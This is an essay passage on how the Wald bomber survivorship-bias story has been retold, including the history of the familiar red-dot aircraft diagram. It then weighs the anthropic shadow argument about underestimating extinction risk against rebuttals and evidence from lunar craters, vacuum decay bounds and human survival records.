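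Sweetman traces the next stage to Howard Wainer, a statistician who told the story in lectures and books in the late 1990s and illustrated it with a simple drawing. Sweetman mostly blames Ellenberg for later embellishments. But Cook and Mother Jones published versions several years before Ellenberg's book, and Ellenberg was more careful than some about the engines. In a passage that the blog post *Survivorship bias* (2019) reproduces, he writes that the returning planes had "not so many" holes in the engines, which is compatible with Wald's examples.

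| Version | Planes | What the statisticians do | Holes in the vital parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallis, 1980 | Planes returning from combat | Wald devises methods of estimation | Fewer than elsewhere | Not stated |
| Stigler, 1989 | Fighters | They point out the fallacy | Fewest; no serious scar on the pilot's head | Not stated |
| Ellenberg, 2014 | American planes over Europe | Wald gives officers an answer they did not expect | "Not so many" in the engines | The military quickly adopts his recommendations |
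| Michelsen, 2021 or later | Navy and Army bombers | Wald has the damage plotted and says where to put armor | None in the engines | The military takes his advice, probably saving many airmen |

### The picture with the red dots

Michelsen also prints the familiar drawing of a plane covered in red dots and describes it as the graphic that came out of Wald's project, but the drawing is much more recent. In *Abraham Wald and the airplane diagram with red bullet holes*, Cameron Moll says he made the original around 2005 for talks to web designers. He writes that the dots were fictitious and that he had put them on a "poorly-chosen commercial aircraft outline".

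Liu found the picture in a presentation Moll gave in Dallas in September 2006, and identified the plane as probably a C-47, a military transport. Casselman was amused to see that plane in accounts of the story, since it carried cargo and rarely saw combat.

In November 2016 the Wikipedia contributor McGeddon replaced the aircraft in the diagram with a Lockheed Ventura, and most people now know this version. The Ventura was at least a bomber, but Sweetman points out that the navy used it mostly to hunt submarines and attack ships. Liu notes that the dots in both versions cover the area between the inner engines, which the Germans considered the most sensitive part of the B-17 and the B-24.

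The caption that Michelsen reproduces describes the damage pattern as hypothetical but loosely based on "data" from Wald. According to the caption, planes survived 60 percent of engine hits and closer to 95 percent of hits to the fuselage or fuel system. The engine and fuselage figures match Part V, where the data are invented, but Wald's figure for the fuel system is 85 percent. If planes survived 60 percent of engine hits, the picture should have some dots on the engines, but it has none. Plus' *Selection and survivorship bias* credits the US Air Force for the "hit plot concept", which could easily lead readers to think the dots record real damage.

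The Air Force did have real plots of this kind. The one cited in the caption shows the F-4 Phantom, a jet fighter, and was published in 1991. An online commenter says an F-4 picture appeared earlier, in Robert Ball's 1985 textbook *The Fundamentals of Aircraft Combat Survivability Analysis and Design*, but the 1991 plot is not evidence for that date. According to another reader, Ball's book describes F-4s that returned from combat with no holes in the narrowest part of the tail. Engineers found that all the hydraulic lines for the tail controls ran close together there, so one hit could cut them all. They moved the lines apart instead of adding armor.

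## Anthropic shadow: survivor reasoning applied to human extinction

*The Athropic Shadow* (Braverman, 2018) quotes an article in The Atlantic that applies the bomber story to the Earth. The planet has 100-mile craters from the past billion years but no 600-mile craters. According to the article, this may be because an impact of that size would have left nobody to look for the crater. The missing craters would then resemble the missing engine hits, and the geological record would make the Earth look safer than it is.

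Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom had already worked out the general argument in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), without mentioning Wald's bombers. The anthropic shadow is the proposed tendency of observers to underestimate the rate of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

### How large the effect would be

Suppose that in some past period a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, had probability P of happening. If it happened, it had probability Q of killing all observers or their ancestors. (The paper uses Q for the chance of survival instead, so its formula looks different.) Survivors then find a catastrophe in their past with probability

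P(1 − Q) / (1 − PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the catastrophe happened and left survivors, and the denominator is the chance that anyone is left, whether or not it happened.

If P = 0.5, the catastrophe strikes 500 of 1,000 planets. If Q = 0.9, it kills everyone on 450 of them. Of the 550 planets still inhabited, only 50, or 9 percent, have been struck. Inhabitants who took this for the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q = 0.1, 950 planets are still inhabited and 450 of them, or 47 percent, have been struck, which is close to the true 50 percent.

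The underestimate is larger for rarer catastrophes, but it never exceeds a factor of 1/(1 − Q). Survivors can be wrong by a factor of ten only if the catastrophe kills everyone at least nine times out of ten. If Q = 1, survivors never find such a catastrophe in their past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can have no confidence in historical estimates of these events.

This limits the argument more than some of its defenders recognize. The forum post *We live in the luckiest timeline* says people can draw "basically zero insight" about existential risks from having survived the Cold War and COVID, but COVID was never likely to kill everyone. Another post defending the shadow, *We've been fine before so we'll be fine again is a fallacy*, cites estimates that an all-out nuclear war today would kill around 70 percent of the world's population, and considers extinction unlikely. If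 that is right, most worlds that had fought a nuclear war would still have people, so the absence of such a war from our past is fairly ordinary evidence.

Ćirković and colleagues are more careful, restricting the claim to hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, that remain uncertain, and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth. As a possible illustration, they plot known craters by size and age. The area for large, recent craters is empty, and the only clear outlier is the 65-million-year-old Chicxulub crater. But giant impacts are rare, so a short recent period would probably contain none even without the shadow.

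### Does survival count as evidence?

Suppose a catastrophe that always kills everyone has a probability of either 1 percent or 50 percent per period, and ten periods pass without one. The chance of this is about 90 percent at the lower risk and about one in 1,000 at the higher. If survival counts as evidence, the record therefore favors the lower risk by about 900 to 1. The record favors neither if survival is taken as given, because a clean record is then certain under both hypotheses.

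Thomas (2024), a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that survival counts as evidence about extinction risk. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, and it doesn't matter in itself that they could not have had different evidence. Thomas gives the example of Sarah, who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only larger fish. Normally she could infer little about smaller fish from her catch. But if she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the large holes are evidence that there are no small ones, even though she could not have caught a small fish in either case.

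Thomas makes the same point about survivorship bias. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing about the diet from the fact that none of them died of a heart attack before 100. If the researcher had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence for it. How much humanity's survival tells us about extinction risk depends on which of these two situations ours resembles.

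Thomas finds that two effects cancel out for catastrophes that sometimes leave survivors. Suppose each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending life, and the survivors of eleven periods find exactly one eruption in their record. They observe a rate of 1 in 11, but as the planets above show, survivors would typically see that rate if the true rate were 1 in 2.

| Evidence | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 11 | Chance if the true rate is 1 in 2 | Rate it favors |
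|---|---|---|---|
| Life survives eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Survivors find exactly one eruption | 10% | 39% | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 3.9% | 0.05% | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The argument for the shadow uses only the second row. Thomas compares this to base-rate neglect, the mistake of interpreting a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Given both pieces of evidence, the best estimate is the observed rate, as it would be for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a 2022 forum post by Toby Crisford, reaches a similar result by replacing survival with a blue sky, which is more likely when the unknown probability is low. Observers who take the sky into account at every step reach the same estimate as those who ignore it.

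A defender could reply that survivors are a biased group. If many planets share the same true risk, the rates their survivors observe will on average be too low, so it seems that survivors should correct their estimates upward. Thomas agrees that the observed rates would be too low on average, but not that survivors should correct for this. Survivors don't know the true risk, and they have to consider that safe planets produce many more survivors than dangerous ones.

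Thomas argues that our position inside the filter does not change what we should infer from our survival, using the example of Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill, unlike Jack, could have discovered that an eruption had ended life on Earth. She should clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. Jack knows the same facts about volcanoes and the Earth's history. He also knows that he is Jack, but he learns nothing more about eruptions from this, so he should agree with her.

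The forum post *Anthropically Blind* objects that reasoning by the shadow is reflectively inconsistent, meaning roughly that people would not choose in advance to reason that way. Suppose that, before the ten periods begin, someone considers the 1 percent and 50 percent risks equally likely and plans which bets to make if still alive at the end. They should plan to bet heavily on 1 percent, because the risk is low in nearly all the cases where they survive. If they later take survival as given, they would abandon that plan, even though they made it for this situation.

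### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

The best remaining defense of the anthropic shadow depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, they consider the probability of each possible universe that contains observers, then treat themselves as a random observer within it. Under the self-indication assumption, they also weight each universe by the number of observers it contains.

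In *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, Jessica Taylor applies both rules to the Cold War. She imagines a single inhabited world in which the war had either a 99 percent or a 10 percent chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely at the start. A billion people live before the war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. For someone born after the war, both rules favor the lower risk by 90 to 1, although the self-indication assumption already favors it slightly at the start because safer worlds have more people.

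Taylor notes that the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions can disagree when the universes that fit the evidence have different populations. An anthropic shadow is therefore still possible in such cases. Suppose that the universe has a million planets like the early Earth, all with the same unknown rate of sterilizing catastrophes, and that observers evolve only after ten periods. At 1 percent per period, about 904,000 planets survive that long, and at 50 percent only about 980 do. Observers exist in both cases, and all of them find no sterilizing catastrophe in their planet's past. Under the self-sampling assumption, this gives them no reason to prefer the lower rate, whereas the self-indication assumption favors it by about 900 to 1.

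So someone who believes in a very large universe and accepts the self-sampling assumption can consistently believe in the anthropic shadow, at least for catastrophes that would have struck before observers evolved. But they will also have trouble avoiding the doomsday argument. If humanity is initially equally likely to number a billion or a trillion people in total, anyone among the first billion who accepts the self-sampling assumption should favor the smaller total by 1,000 to 1. The self-indication assumption avoids this, but Taylor considers some of its other consequences just as counterintuitive.

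Thomas prefers not to rely on either rule. He starts from the ordinary practice of matching one's confidence in an event to its known chance, and thinks it would be unfortunate if people had to settle questions about the number of observers before they could reason about a coin. This is reasonable, but he acknowledges that philosophers disagree about when the practice applies. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom do not seem to have published a reply.

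### One plane that came home

Wald's position differed from ours in three ways. He knew how many planes had set out, and without that number the damage to the returning planes would have been consistent with any chance of surviving a hit. He also had data on many planes, which had taken different numbers of hits. Finally, his own survival didn't depend on the planes returning, so he could have counted the losses even if every plane had gone down. We don't know how many planets like Earth there were, we have the history of only one, and nobody on Earth could have recorded its sterilization.

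The first two differences are about the amount of evidence. Earth's history is like the record of a single bomber that has flown many missions and always come home. The mechanics at the airfield can't learn much about which of its parts are vulnerable, but they can reasonably conclude that the missions are not extremely dangerous. The dispute is over the third difference. Thomas argues that the pilot should agree with the mechanics, because they all know the same facts about the missions. A defender of the shadow would say that the mechanics could have seen the plane fail to return, while the pilot could not.

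Wald proposed using firing trials to learn where hits fall, rather than inferring everything from the returning planes. Scientists can do something similar with catastrophes if they find evidence that would be visible even if the Earth had been less lucky.

### Evidence from outside the filter

For asteroids, the obvious place to look is the Moon. In 2010 Ćirković and colleagues thought this impractical, because nobody could precisely date a large set of lunar craters and most of the big ones came from an unusually violent period about four billion years ago. Mazrouei, Ghent and colleagues (2019), in *Earth and Moon impact flux increased at the end of the Paleozoic*, estimated crater ages from the boulders that large impacts scatter. These boulders stay warmer than the surrounding dust during the lunar night and break down over about a billion years. The team dated 111 craters at least 10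 kilometers wide, using heat measurements from an orbiting spacecraft and nine craters of known age for calibration.

They compared these with 38 craters on Earth at least 20 kilometers wide. Both records had a similar mix of sizes, and both fit an increase in the impact rate by a factor of about 2.6 some 290 million years ago. They wanted to know whether erosion had removed craters from the Earth, but the comparison is also relevant to the anthropic shadow. If observer selection had hidden many large impacts, the Earth should have unusually few large craters for its number of small ones.

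It is a weak test of the impacts that matter most, though. *Number of near-Earth objects and formation of lunar craters* (2020) matches lunar craters of 15 kilometers or more with asteroids about a kilometer across, which are much too small to end all life. It also suggests that there may be more such craters than the 2019 data indicate. And the Moon has only about one-thirteenth of Earth's surface area, so it has probably been hit by few giant asteroids in the past billion years.

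Telescopes provide more direct evidence because they can find asteroids that have not hit anything. Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that these searches now matter more than craters for estimating the danger, though they allow a faint possibility that large, dark objects have escaped notice. The shadow therefore makes little practical difference to estimates of asteroid risk.

Vacuum decay is a harder case. It is a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Some feared that particle accelerators might trigger it. The astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued in 1983 that accelerators were safe because the Earth and Moon had survived more energetic collisions from cosmic rays for 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because vacuum decay would leave no one to observe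 it.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom look for objects whose destruction people could have survived. The solar system's other planets have not collapsed into black holes, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old, which limits the rate of most planet-destroying events. But vacuum decay would arrive at the same moment as the light from anything it had destroyed, so seeing old stars does not limit its rate.

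For vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay often destroyed space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before destruction was likely. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculate that if vacuum decay struck a given place once every 2.5 billion years on average, only 5 percent of observers would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. If it struck once every 1.1 billion years, only 0.1 percent would. They conclude that it strikes a given place at most about once per billion years. Natural collisions are at least 1,000 times as frequent as those in accelerators, so the annual risk from accelerators is below one in a trillion.

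The calculation assumes a constant rate and depends on the model of planet formation, but Tegmark and Bostrom expect better data to change the limit only modestly. Thomas raises the more basic objection that they use the Earth's late formation as evidence but take its survival as given. If survival also counts as evidence, the 95 percent limit on the average time between such events rises from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years, which makes the universe look safer, though both figures are reassuring.

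*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) estimates limits on natural extinction risk from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. With a constant annual risk μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would make 200,000 years of survival a million times less likely than a risk of 1 in 100 million would, so the paper treats 1 in 14,000 as an almost certain upper limit. If survival need only be ten times less likely, the limit is 1 in 87,000. The same tenfold standard gives a limit of 1 in 870,000 for the whole genus *Homo*, which is about two million years old.

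They then ask whether the shadow could have misled them. A species may need a long time to develop science, in which case any species able to study its own past will find a long one. If science depends on one chance development, this effect changes the limits by less than a factor of two, however unlikely that development is. This is because where extinction comes quickly, only species that develop science quickly will ever have it. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, most species with science would find a record of only about 1,000 years, but ours is at least 200 times as long.

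The exception is a world in which science always takes nearly the same amount of time to develop. If it always took exactly 200,000 years, a survival record of that length would provide no evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider this implausible because artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before modern behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks they didn't need the correction, because surviving long enough to develop science is itself evidence of low risk. When he includes that evidence, he gets their original limits again.

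Other species provide a partial check, because paleontologists can study mammals that died out, much as an air force might study wrecked planes. By the highest estimate that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, a typical mammal species has an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000, and the median human-like species lasted about 620,000 years. Both figures are consistent with their limits for *Homo sapiens*. But this evidence is still partly subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be here to study fossils if a catastrophe had sterilized the planet.

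They also report evidence about how deadly supervolcanoes are. Ćirković and colleagues mention a hypothesis that the Toba eruption in Sumatra, 74,000 years ago, reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. Later archaeological work found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time. If eruptions of that size usually leave plenty of survivors, anthropic shadow causes us to undercount them only slightly.

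None of these limits covers dangers that our ancestors didn't face, such as nuclear weapons. In *A Pin and a Balloon*, Turchin (2022) accepts the anthropic shadow but thinks that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's expected habitable future by a factor of only 10 to 100, which still leaves millions of years. He worries, though, that a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human disturbance could set it off. His main example is runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, the Earth's long survival is evidence against such fragility, but only under conditions the planet has already been through.
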